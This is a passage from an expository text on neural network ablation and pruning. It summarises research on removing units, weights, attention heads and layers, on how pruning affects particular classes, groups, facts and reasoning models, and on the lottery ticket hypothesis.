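Removing one unit can lower accuracy on a class by 23 points, so removing a small group might leave the network unable to recognize the class. Zhou and colleagues tested this by removing units one at a time, always choosing the unit whose removal would most reduce accuracy on a given class. On average, removing five units this way reduced accuracy on the class by about 28 percent, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40 percent. Accuracy on individual classes became very low after 10 to 15 removals. Removing random units made a negligible difference.

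A search like this exaggerates the damage if it uses the same images to choose units and to measure the effect of removing them, because it favors units that happen to matter for those images. Bau and colleagues avoided this by ranking units on training images and measuring the damage on validation images. They studied VGG-16, a larger convolutional network also trained on Places. For each class, they ranked each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much damage removing it alone caused, then removed whole groups.

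The table gives their results for ski resorts. The middle column is accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, with the two groups weighted equally, so guessing would get 50 percent. The last column is ordinary accuracy over all 365 classes, where guessing would get 0.27 percent.

| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
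| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The results were similar for other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0 percent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percent.

Within this layer, the 20 units are necessary for recognizing ski resorts and nearly sufficient. They still rely on the network's other layers, all of which Bau and colleagues left intact, including the 12 convolutional layers that supply the units' input.

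The 20 units also serve classes other than ski resorts. Removing them lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points, which is about 256 points when added up over 365 classes. Ski resorts could account for at most 100 of those, so more than half of the loss fell on other classes. This fits with what the four most important units detect, which is snow, mountains, houses and trees. They each detect one visual feature that is useful for recognizing many scenes. Bau and colleagues also found that the units that were easiest to match with a human concept tended to be important for many classes, while those that mattered for one class or none were harder to interpret.

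Bau and colleagues found something similar when they removed the 20 units that best matched trees from a network that generates pictures of churches. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3 percent over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed the same, with walls and windows appearing where the trees had been. The pictures looked about as realistic as before, so a test of overall realism might not have detected the change.

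The pattern also appears in audio. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) describes a model in which 26 neurons responded specifically to both classical music and jazz. Ablating them changed accuracy on individual genres, including improvements for country and pop, while ablating random neurons had no effect.

### Small networks and pairs of units

In a small enough network, removing one unit can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a perceptron on MNIST with 30 hidden units, 20 in the first layer and 10 in the second, and it classified 94.6 percent of the test digits correctly. Ablating one unit in the first layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 points overall and by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. The perceptron that Morcos and colleagues used to test selectivity was larger, with two hidden layers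 of 128 units each, so it had more room for duplicate and unused units.

Removing another unit in the small network lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly because the network then failed on the digit 1. The unit is specialized, but removing it still affects overall accuracy noticeably because there are only ten classes. Four of the 20 units in the first layer had little effect on anything.

Meyes and colleagues also found that removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. They suggested that training had led the network to misclassify a few digits in order to get many others right.

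The same experiments show why a unit that looks unimportant for a class may still contribute to it. When Meyes and colleagues removed the first two units described above together, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s that it could still classify correctly after losing either one alone. They took this kind of result as a sign of redundant representations. It would also happen if each unit made a small contribution to recognizing a 6 and the network needed at least one of the two contributions.

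They then removed groups of similar feature maps from VGG-19, a large network trained on ImageNet, one layer at a time. The most important layers differed somewhat from class to class, and accuracy on some classes again improved. They also removed a quarter of the feature maps in the two layers where ablation did the most damage overall, then trained the network further. After one pass through the training data, its top-five accuracy (how often the correct class was among its five best guesses) was within one point of the original. The trained network relied on those feature maps, but the rest of it could quickly learn to compensate for their loss.

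### Does a network need to learn selective units?

Ablation tests a finished network, whose other units learned to work alongside the one that is now missing. It can't show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place, or whether it would have done better without them. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed selectivity during training. They added a term to the training loss:

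loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

Training penalizes selectivity when α is negative and rewards it when α is positive. The mean covers all units in the convolutional layers. Leavitt and Morcos left out the output layer, which has to be selective because it predicts the class. They trained 20 networks for each setting on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

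| Network and dataset | Reduction in mean selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of 5 | Fell by 0.5 points |
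| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of 10 | Fell by about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. Even the smallest reward tested significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and the largest reduced it to about 25 percent.

The penalty might only shift class-selective responses from single units to weighted combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching each layer for the most selective combinations. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the penalty hadn't simply shifted the responses. However, the combinations were still more selective than the single units, and the penalty barely affected them in the last two convolutional layers. Near the output, combinations of several units apparently still separated the classes.

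These experiments show that a network can classify images well with much less selective units than it would normally learn, but not that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective units. Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet used its bed unit to recognize bedrooms, even if the same network could have learned to recognize them another way. Leavitt and Morcos also report accuracy over all classes, so the two-point gain on Tiny ImageNet could include losses on some of them. And findings about selectivity for classes may not apply to selectivity for features. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which ablating units that responded strongly to edges at one angle did more damage than ablating less selective units.

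Selective units may also matter while a network is learning and become less important afterwards. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 networks during training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data. Over the next few passes, it fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. A strong penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers reduced accuracy if it applied from the start of training, but made little difference if it began after the first pass or later. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that the selective units in these layers of a finished network are mostly left over from early training.

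This would explain why selective units seem dispensable. In the early and middle layers of the finished networks, removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units at random. In the last group of layers it did more damage, whereas Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship in later layers between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it. Ranadive and colleagues removed units cumulatively, while Morcos and colleagues removed them one at a time. Accuracy on a class may hold up after the loss of any one of its selective units but fall once all of them are gone.

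### What a small change in overall accuracy rules out

A small fall in overall accuracy can hide a large loss in one class more easily when the dataset has many classes. If accuracy falls by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, the net loss across the ten classes adds up to 2 points, so one class can lose much more than that only if others improve by nearly as much. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the same fall could mean that accuracy has dropped to zero on two classes and stayed the same on the rest. Reporting the change in each class, alongside the changes caused by removing random directions, would reveal most of these losses.

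Accuracy on a single class still averages over different kinds of image. In their small MNIST network, Meyes and colleagues found a unit whose removal made the network misclassify certain 1s, 6s and 9s, and within each class most of the misclassified digits looked alike. Pruning can also mostly harm rare examples within a class. Test loss can detect small contributions from a unit that accuracy misses, because it reflects a drop in confidence even when the answer stays the same, but it is also usually averaged over the whole test set.

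If removing a unit barely changes overall accuracy, we can reasonably conclude that few of the network's correct answers on that test depend on that unit alone. But the network may still use the unit, and knowing what it responds to may still help explain how the network works. Removing the bed unit, for example, changes overall accuracy by only a fifth of a percentage point, but the unit helps explain how the network recognizes a bedroom.

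## How much of a trained network can be pruned, and what is lost?

Pruning removes much more of a network than studies that remove one unit at a time. Engineers have pruned nine-tenths of an image classifier's weights without lowering its overall accuracy. This result depends on which weights they remove and whether they retrain the network. It also depends on the test, because an average score can hide losses in particular classes, facts or skills.

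### Estimating what a weight is worth

The most direct way to find out how much a weight matters is to set it to zero, measure the loss and then restore the weight. Doing this for every weight in a large network would take too long. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990) instead estimated each weight's effect from the shape of the training loss around the trained weights.

If each weight wᵢ changes by a small amount dᵢ, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

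change in loss ≈ Σ gᵢdᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢdᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ (the last sum covers pairs of different weights)

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i, and hᵢᵢ is the curvature, or how fast that slope changes as weight i changes. The term hᵢⱼ is how fast the same slope changes as weight j changes.

Three assumptions simplify this formula. The first is that higher-order terms are small enough to ignore. The second is that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where every slope gᵢ is zero. The third is that weights don't interact, so the last sum vanishes and the damage from removing several weights is the sum of the damage from removing each. Removing a weight means changing it by −wᵢ, so the estimated damage, which Le Cun and colleagues called the weight's *saliency*, is

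saliency = ½ hᵢᵢwᵢ²

A small weight can therefore matter more than a large one if its curvature is high. Suppose a network computes 2a + 0.5b from two unrelated inputs and fits its training data perfectly. Input a is always 0.5 or −0.5, input b is always 6 or −6, and the loss is half the average squared error. For this loss, the curvature for a weight is the average square of its input, which is 0.25 for a and 36 for b. The weight of 2 has a saliency of ½ × 0.25 × 2² = 0.5, and the weight of 0.5 has a saliency of ½ × 36 × 0.5² = 4.5, which is nine times as high. Removing the smaller weight changes the output by 3, while removing the larger one changes it by 1.

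The third assumption fails when weights have overlapping effects. Suppose two weights of 1 multiply inputs that are always equal, either both 1 or both −1. Each weight has a saliency of 0.5, so removing both should raise the loss by 1. But removing both changes the output by 2, which raises the loss by 2. If an engineer instead removes one weight and raises the other to 2, the output doesn't change.

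Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, accounted for interactions between weights by using all the second derivatives of the error. They reported that Optimal Brain Damage and pruning by size often remove the wrong weights, and that their method could remove more weights for the same training error.

Le Cun and colleagues tested saliency on a network that recognized handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable weights. Removing the least salient weights first raised the loss much less than removing the smallest first. Random removal raised the loss too much to plot on the same graph. The predicted increase in loss matched the actual increase for about the first 800 removals, or 30 percent of the weights. After that, the predictions were too low, partly because interactions between the removed weights mattered more.

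### Pruning with and without retraining

Magnitude pruning is a shortcut that removes the weights closest to zero. It would rank weights in the same order as saliency if they all had the same curvature. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) combined magnitude pruning with retraining. They trained a network, removed every weight whose magnitude was below a threshold, trained the remaining weights further, and repeated the cycle.

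Pruning reduced AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, or 11 percent of the original number, and its ImageNet error went from 42.78 to 42.77 percent. VGG-16 went from 138 million weights to 10.3 million, or 7.5 percent, and its error fell slightly, from 31.50 to 31.34 percent.

These totals reflect some layers more than others. AlexNet has about 59 million of its weights in three fully connected layers, which kept about 10 percent. Its convolutional layers kept about 37 percent, and the first of them kept 84 percent. In a small digit classifier, most of the surviving first-layer weights connect to pixels near the center of the image, where the digits are. Many of the removed weights were connected to pixels at the edges, which rarely carry any information.

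Without retraining, AlexNet could lose half of its weights without losing accuracy, but its accuracy started to fall when about a third remained. With repeated pruning and retraining, its accuracy held until about a tenth remained. The original computation could therefore survive the removal of somewhere between half and two-thirds of the weights, and pruning beyond that relied on retraining to adapt the remaining weights. Retraining AlexNet took 173 hours, compared with 75 hours for the original training.

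With retraining, Le Cun and colleagues could likewise remove about 60 percent of the weights in the 1990 digit network and see almost no change in training or test error. Both groups retrained the surviving weights from their trained values, whereas lottery-ticket experiments reset them to their starting values.

Han and colleagues compared two penalties on weight size during training. The one that pushes more weights close to zero gave better accuracy immediately after pruning, but the one that mainly shrinks the largest weights gave better accuracy after retraining.

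### Which classes and images suffer

A pruned network can keep the same error rate and still give different answers. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each of several levels of pruning, removing weights gradually during training so that the rest could adapt. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. They also counted how many of the 50,000 test images had a different most common label among the 30 pruned networks than among 30 unpruned ones.

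| Weights kept | Accuracy | Classes with an unusual change | Images with a new usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76.68% | – | – |
| 70% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 30% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 10% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 100%, at 16-bit precision | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

The 70 percent row is probably mostly noise. Hooker and colleagues tested 1,000 classes at the 5 percent significance level, so about 50 should pass by chance. Storing the weights at lower precision, which hardly affects a network, gave counts similar to that row's. But chance can't explain 372 or 637 classes. Some of these classes did better than average, but the losses were far larger than the gains, so the damage was more concentrated.

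The affected images were also unusually difficult. Unpruned networks classified only 39.8 percent of them correctly. In a study, 85 people judged that 20 percent of a sample of these images had a wrong or inadequate label and that 44 percent required telling apart very similar classes, compared with 9 percent of other images in each case. Some of the changed answers therefore reflect ambiguous images rather than lost abilities. But pruned networks were also less accurate on corrupted images. With 10 percent of weights kept, accuracy on images with one kind of noise fell by 40 percent relative to the unpruned networks.

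Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, compared the effects of pruning across groups of people instead of classes. Their networks classified photographs of celebrities by whether the person had blond hair. Removing 95 percent of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.7 to 93.4 percent. The pruned networks wrongly labeled men without blond hair as blond about 50 percent more often, but made the same mistake with women only 6 percent more often.

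Hooker and colleagues concluded that pruning sacrifices rare groups to preserve overall performance, and pointed out that blond men made up only 0.85 percent of the training images. Their figures only partly support this conclusion. The error rate for men who aren't blond, a common group, rose by half, but only from 0.9 to 1.4 percent. The networks missed 63 percent of blond men before pruning and about 68 percent afterwards. For blond women, the miss rate rose from 19 to about 27 percent, a larger increase than for blond men in both absolute and relative terms. The total error rate rose by about a quarter for both sexes. Among men, however, it rose by 49 percent for those labeled old and 8 percent for those labeled young, so the damage was uneven, though not always greatest for the rarest group.

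### Removing heads and layers

Structured pruning removes larger parts of a network, which makes it easier to tell whether the network relies on many components or only a few. Much of this work is on the *transformer*, the design behind most language models. Each transformer layer has several *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text, and a fully connected part, which processes each position separately.

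In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads from a trained translation model without retraining it. When they removed the encoder's 96 self-attention heads one at a time, only 8 made a statistically significant difference to translation quality, and half of those removals improved it. But they could remove only about 20 percent of the model's heads together before quality fell noticeably, compared with about 40 percent for BERT, a model that classifies text. Most heads could be removed individually but not all at once, which suggests that many of them duplicated other heads or made small contributions, rather than being unused.

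*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) describes a translation model that continued training while a penalty switched off attention heads. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the model's BLEU score, a 100-point measure of similarity to human translations, by only 0.15 points. The last heads to be removed had recognizable functions, such as attending to the neighboring word or following grammatical relations. As with individual weights, further training allowed much more pruning.

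The effect of removing a whole layer depends heavily on how the layers are connected. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) found that removing any one layer from a VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, but removing one from a residual network usually had little effect. In a residual network, shortcuts carry a layer's input past it and add it to the output. Two layers with shortcuts therefore give four routes through the network, and removing one layer leaves two of them. A VGG network has no shortcuts, so its only route passes through every layer and is broken when any layer is removed.

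Transformers have these shortcuts too. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of later layers from language models and then trained the models briefly. In some models, scores on question-answering tests held up until nearly half of the layers were gone, then fell sharply. Removing a layer can also worsen one measure but not another. When Le Cun and colleagues cut the second-to-last layer from an earlier digit network, its squared error on the training set rose tenfold, but it classified slightly more of the test digits correctly.

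Short-answer tests may miss how structured pruning affects performance on longer tasks. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes earlier work in which models pruned this way still did well on short or shallow reasoning problems but much worse on problems that needed long chains of reasoning.

### Pruning a language model in one step

Retraining a large language model after pruning takes a lot of computation, so since 2023 researchers have focused on one-shot methods, which prune a model using a small sample of text and no further training. They usually measure the damage with *perplexity*, which is lower when the model is better at predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word). A perplexity of 6 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among six tokens.

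Magnitude pruning often fails badly in large language models. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) removed the two smallest of every four neighboring weights in Qwen-2.5-7B, a pattern called 2:4 that some hardware can exploit, and the model's perplexity rose to 5,975. They attribute such failures to a few inputs in each layer that are far larger than the others, so even small weights on those inputs have large effects, as in the two-weight example. In extreme cases, removing a single weight can disable a language model.

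*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Wanda, which corrects for this by scoring each weight as its size times the typical size of its input. For each unit, it then removes the incoming weights with the lowest scores. In the two-weight example, the scores are 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 × 6 = 3, so Wanda keeps the smaller weight. This ranking is the same as the 1990 saliency formula would give if the loss were the squared error in the unit's total input.

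*SparseGPT* (2023), by Frantar and Alistarh, reports removing 50 to 60 percent of the weights from OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B with only minor losses. At 60 percent, that is more than 100 billion weights from each model. The method also adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's output close to the original, much as raising a weight from 1 to 2 can make up for removing another weight of 1 on an identical input.

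Newer models don't seem to tolerate pruning quite as well. In experiments by Wagner and colleagues, removing half the weights with Wanda raised the perplexity of LLaMA-3-8B from 5.8 to 9.0 and that of the larger Qwen-2.5-32B from 4.9 to 6.1. One possible reason is that OPT models were trained on little text for their size. OPT-175B was trained on about one token per weight, while LLaMA-13B was trained on 77, so OPT may have had more spare capacity. But the models differ in many other ways, so this remains a guess.

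Researchers are still refining the choice of weights. *ROSE* (2026), for example, changes the order in which SparseGPT prunes. Wagner and colleagues found that adapting the remaining weights can make this choice much less important. They adjusted one part of a pruned model at a time so that its output matched the original model's, which took about an hour and a half for a model with 7 or 8 billion weights. For Qwen-2.5-7B with the 2:4 pattern, perplexity fell as follows:

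| Method for choosing weights | Before adapting | After adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 5,975 | 10.2 |
| Wanda | 16.0 | 9.6 |
| SparseGPT | 13.0 | 9.7 |

Three different selections of half the weights worked about equally well once the remaining weights had adapted, so the model can relearn its task with more than one set of weights. Fitting each weight matrix separately worked less well because small errors in one matrix added to those in the next. When several matrices were adjusted together, changes in one could offset errors in another.

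### Facts fail before reading does

Perplexity averages over every token in a text, most of which don't test any particular fact. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) measured separately how well models recall facts and how well they use information in the prompt. They used SparseGPT to prune four OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights. The table shows how far they could prune before average accuracy fell by more than 5 percent relative to the full models.

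| Task | Lowest share of weights kept |
|---|---|
| Recall a fact without help (TriviaQA) | 70% |
| Recall a fact without help (WebQuestions) | 60% |
| Answer with evidence in the prompt (TriviaQA) | 50% |
| Answer with evidence in the prompt (NaturalQuestions) | 40% |
| Learn a simple rule from examples in the prompt | 40% |
| Answer from a prompt that contradicts a known fact | 30% |

Fact recall began to fail at levels of pruning that barely affected the other tasks. One likely reason is that each question needs only one of the huge number of facts a model stores, while almost every prompt needs the same reading skills. The last row may exaggerate how well pruning preserves reading skills, because a model that has lost a fact can more easily use a different answer given in the prompt.

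Smaller models trained from scratch showed the same pattern, so the loss of facts isn't specific to pruning. Jin and colleagues also suggested that learning from the prompt depends on a remarkably small set of weights. However, the 40 percent of weights that remained in the 33-billion-weight model amount to about 13 billion, and SparseGPT had adjusted them.

The results are less clear for structured pruning. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.2 3B after SliceGPT, an existing pruning method, removed a quarter of the model. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, fell from 60.5 to 43.5 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the model lost 48 percent of its advantage over guessing. It lost 29 percent of that advantage on two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, which is consistent with knowledge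 being more fragile. But it also lost 41 percent on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene and depends less on memorized facts.

### Reasoning models that never finish

Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, so small errors can accumulate. If a model has a 1 percent chance of making an unrecoverable error at each step, it will complete 100 steps correctly only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A level of pruning that looks harmless in tests of single answers can therefore reduce accuracy on long problems.

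Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, used SparseGPT to prune six reasoning models with up to 14 billion weights. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B lost accuracy on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | All weights | 50% kept | 40% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (harder problems) | 88.4% | 82.4% | 67.6% |
| AIME-25 (competition mathematics) | 54.2% | 35.8% | 26.7% |
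| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 73.2% | 62.4% | 37.6% |

Lighter pruning can be harmless. A model with 1.5 billion weights averaged 52.0 percent on these benchmarks before pruning, 52.4 percent with 10 percent of its weights removed, and only 29.2 percent with half removed. This may help explain why *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* found that models with scattered weights removed sometimes did better than unpruned ones.

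Many of the pruned models' failures were answers they never finished. Nguyen and colleagues gave pruned versions of a 7-billion-weight model MATH-500 problems that the full model had solved, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. When they reduced the share of weights kept from 50 to 40 percent, unfinished answers rose from 3.8 to 16.8 percent of the total, while finished but wrong answers rose only from 4.5 to 5.4 percent. In 41 percent of the unfinished attempts at the 40 percent level, the model had already stated the correct answer, typically about an eighth of the way through, but then kept checking and repeating itself. Quadrupling the token limit produced almost no extra correct answers.

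With 40 percent of its weights, the pruned model could still identify a good place to stop, but it rarely reached one by itself. Given the full model's reasoning up to the point where the full model had stopped, it assigned the stop marker a probability above 0.9. With 30 percent of the weights, that probability fell below 0.05. On AIME-25 problems, once the 40 percent version had written a paragraph that largely repeated an earlier one, the next paragraph did the same 33 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the full model.

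Nguyen and colleagues conclude that much of the damage comes from failing to stop rather than failing to reason. To test this, they found a single direction in the model's activations that separated attempts that finished from attempts that looped, and steered the model by adding that direction as it ran. For the 14-billion-weight model pruned to 40 percent of its weights, this raised average accuracy over the three benchmarks only from 44.0 to 47.1 percent, compared with 71.9 percent for the full model. Many attempts still failed to finish, so a better remedy might recover more. Training small additions to the surviving weights raised the pruned model's programming score from 37.6 to 51.8 percent, which suggests that pruning had also removed some ability that steering couldn't restore.

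The location of the pruned weights also matters. In *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025), a 14-billion-weight model scored 95.0 percent on MATH-500 after losing half the weights in the fully connected parts of its first third. With the same pruning throughout the model, it scored 89.6 percent and ran only 22 percent faster than the unpruned model.

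The sample text that a method uses to choose which weights to remove can make an even larger difference. *OBC-Prune* (2026) compares several kinds of sample text for pruning a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model. The pruned model's reasoning collapsed on 52 percent of MATH-500 problems when the method used ordinary web text, but on 16 percent when it used samples of reasoning chosen for their effect on the final answer. Weights that seem unimportant for predicting web text may be needed for mathematical reasoning.

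## What do lottery tickets show about the weights that are removed?

Han and colleagues could remove nine-tenths of AlexNet's weights because retraining adapted the remaining ones. But the remaining weights had already been trained alongside the removed ones, which may have been necessary for learning. Lottery-ticket experiments test this by resetting the remaining weights to their starting values and training them alone. In small image classifiers, the smaller network then learns at least as well as the full network did. The removed weights are therefore unnecessary for learning the task if someone already knows which weights to keep, but the trained full network may still use them.

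### The hypothesis

Engineers had found that the small networks left by pruning were hard to train from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that the networks' starting weights were the cause. They hypothesized that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match it when trained alone from those same starting weights.

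To state this formally, let θ₀ be the list of starting weights and m a mask of zeros and ones. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry, written m ⊙ θ₀, sets the removed weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the full network starts from θ₀ and reaches its lowest validation loss (the loss on a separate set of examples used to decide when to stop) at step j, with test accuracy a. The subnetwork starts from m ⊙ θ₀, keeps its removed weights at zero throughout, and reaches its lowest validation loss at step j′, with test accuracy a′. According to the hypothesis, there is a mask m for which

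j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a, with m keeping far fewer weights than θ₀ contains.

Such a subnetwork is called a *winning ticket* because its weights happened to get good starting values when the network was randomly initialized. The hypothesis is only that at least one exists, so there could be many.

### Finding a ticket

Frankle and Carbin's main method is called *iterative magnitude pruning*:

1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
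2. Train the network.
3. Remove a fixed share of the remaining weights, choosing those closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is small enough, then train it one last time.

Han and colleagues also trained and pruned in cycles, but they left out step 4.

If each round removes 20 percent of the remaining weights, the share left after n rounds is 0.8ⁿ, or about 21 percent after seven rounds. Frankle and Carbin first tried this on LeNet, a fully connected network with about 266,000 weights that classifies MNIST digits. They pruned the weights in the output layer at half that rate, so the actual shares were slightly higher than 0.8ⁿ.

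| Rounds | 0.8ⁿ | Share of weights kept | Result for the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | 51.3% | Learns faster than the full network and is more accurate |
| 7 | 21.0% | 21.1% | Learns fastest, reaching its lowest validation loss 38% earlier |
| 9 | 13.4% | 13.5% | Most accurate, by just over 0.3 points |
| 15 | 3.5% | 3.6% | Back to the full network's speed and accuracy |
| 16 | 2.8% | 2.9% | Less accurate than the full network |

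After 15 rounds, a network with roughly 9,500 weights could learn as quickly and as well as one with 266,000.

The tickets' starting weights were important. When Frankle and Carbin kept the masks but drew new random starting weights, accuracy fell below the full network's once only 21.1 percent of the weights remained, whereas the tickets' accuracy did not fall below it until 2.9 percent remained. At 21 percent, the ticket learned 2.51 times as fast as a network with the same mask and new starting weights, and was half a percentage point more accurate.

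Pruning all at once also produced tickets. They were more accurate than the full network when they kept between 5.17 and 95 percent of the weights. But pruning in repeated rounds produced tickets that were smaller and learned faster.

The gains were larger in three small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Greatest speed-up (share kept) | Greatest gain in test accuracy (share kept) |
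|---|---|---|
| Conv-2 | 3.5 times (8.8%) | 3.4 points (4.6%) |
| Conv-4 | 3.5 times (9.2%) | 3.5 points (11.1%) |
| Conv-6 | 2.5 times (15.1%) | 3.3 points (26.4%) |

The lottery tickets found in Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6 stayed above the full networks' accuracy until only about 2 percent of the weights remained. In Conv-2 and Conv-4, moderate pruning improved accuracy slightly even when the remaining weights were given new starting values, so the choice of which weights to keep was probably useful in itself. The tickets and the full networks all eventually fitted their training images perfectly, but the tickets did better on new images.

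These gains also show that the removed weights affected the original training, and in these cases slowed it down. If they had never affected the output, the surviving weights would have received exactly the same updates without them, and the ticket would have learned at the same speed as the full network.

### Does training look for a ticket?

Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that the training process finds a subnetwork with good starting weights and trains it. This would explain why large networks are easier to train than small ones, because a larger network contains more subnetworks and is more likely to include a good one. They said they hadn't tested this conjecture, which is a much stronger claim than the lottery ticket hypothesis. If it were true, a trained network's output might depend mostly on the weights in the ticket.

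A network can contain a winning ticket even if it uses the weights that pruning removes. Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, that are always equal, and the correct output is their shared value. Training ends with the weights 0.6 and 0.4, so the network computes 0.6a + 0.4b and is always right. Magnitude pruning removes the weight of 0.4. If the other weight is reset and trained alone, it reaches 1 and the network is always right again, so it is a winning ticket with half the weights. But the original network used both weights. Without the second one, and with no retraining, its output would have been 40 percent too small.

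The same gap appears on a larger scale in AlexNet, which could lose far more weights with retraining than without it. Many of the weights that retraining made unnecessary were therefore contributing to the trained network's answers.

Frankle and Carbin found that a ticket's weights move further during training than the other weights. This fits the idea that training concentrates on the ticket, but how the weights were selected could also explain it. Pruning keeps the weights that end up largest, and a weight that starts small has to move a long way to become large.

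### Larger networks need a later start

The original procedure didn't work reliably on deeper networks. Frankle and Carbin trained VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 at its usual learning rate of 0.1 and found that pruned networks did no better with their original starting weights than with new ones. At a rate of 0.01, the pruned networks stayed within one percentage point of the full network's accuracy until 3.5 percent of the weights remained. Raising the rate gradually to 0.1 over the first 10,000 steps worked best and produced tickets with as little as 1.5 percent of the weights.

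In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) found a more general solution called *rewinding*. They reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training, rather than their values before training.

To find out how far into training to rewind, they measured whether a network was *stable*. They trained two copies from the same state, giving each the training images in a different random order and with different random alterations. They then measured the error of networks whose weights lie on the straight line between the two results. Halfway along this line, for example, each weight is the average of its two trained values. They counted the network as stable if the error along the line never exceeded the average error of the two copies by more than two points. An unstable network can reach quite different solutions depending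 on the order of its training images.

At the pruning levels examined most closely, subnetworks matched the full network only if they were stable. A subnetwork of standard VGG-16 that kept 1.5 percent of the weights, reset to their original starting values, was unstable and reached 90.9 percent accuracy, compared with 93.7 percent for the full network. The same mask with new random weights reached 91.0 percent. When the weights were instead rewound to their values from later in training, the subnetworks became stable and began to match the full network at about the same rewinding step.

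| Network | Full network becomes stable | Pruned subnetwork becomes stable |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% of the way through training | 0.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% | 3.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% | 5.5% |

Rewinding weakens the claim about the removed weights. In ResNet-50, every weight takes part in the first 5.5 percent of training and helps determine the values to which the remaining weights are reset. Frankle and colleagues therefore stopped calling these subnetworks winning tickets and called them *matching* subnetworks.

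Maene, Li and Moens (2021) showed in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* that rewinding isn't always necessary. They made each training step less random by using larger batches of images. With large enough batches, they could reset ResNet-20 to its original starting weights and still find tickets, and they report similar results for ResNet-50. They suggest that when researchers fail to find tickets in a large network, the cause is unstable training, and tickets may still exist.

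### Are the original starting weights necessary?

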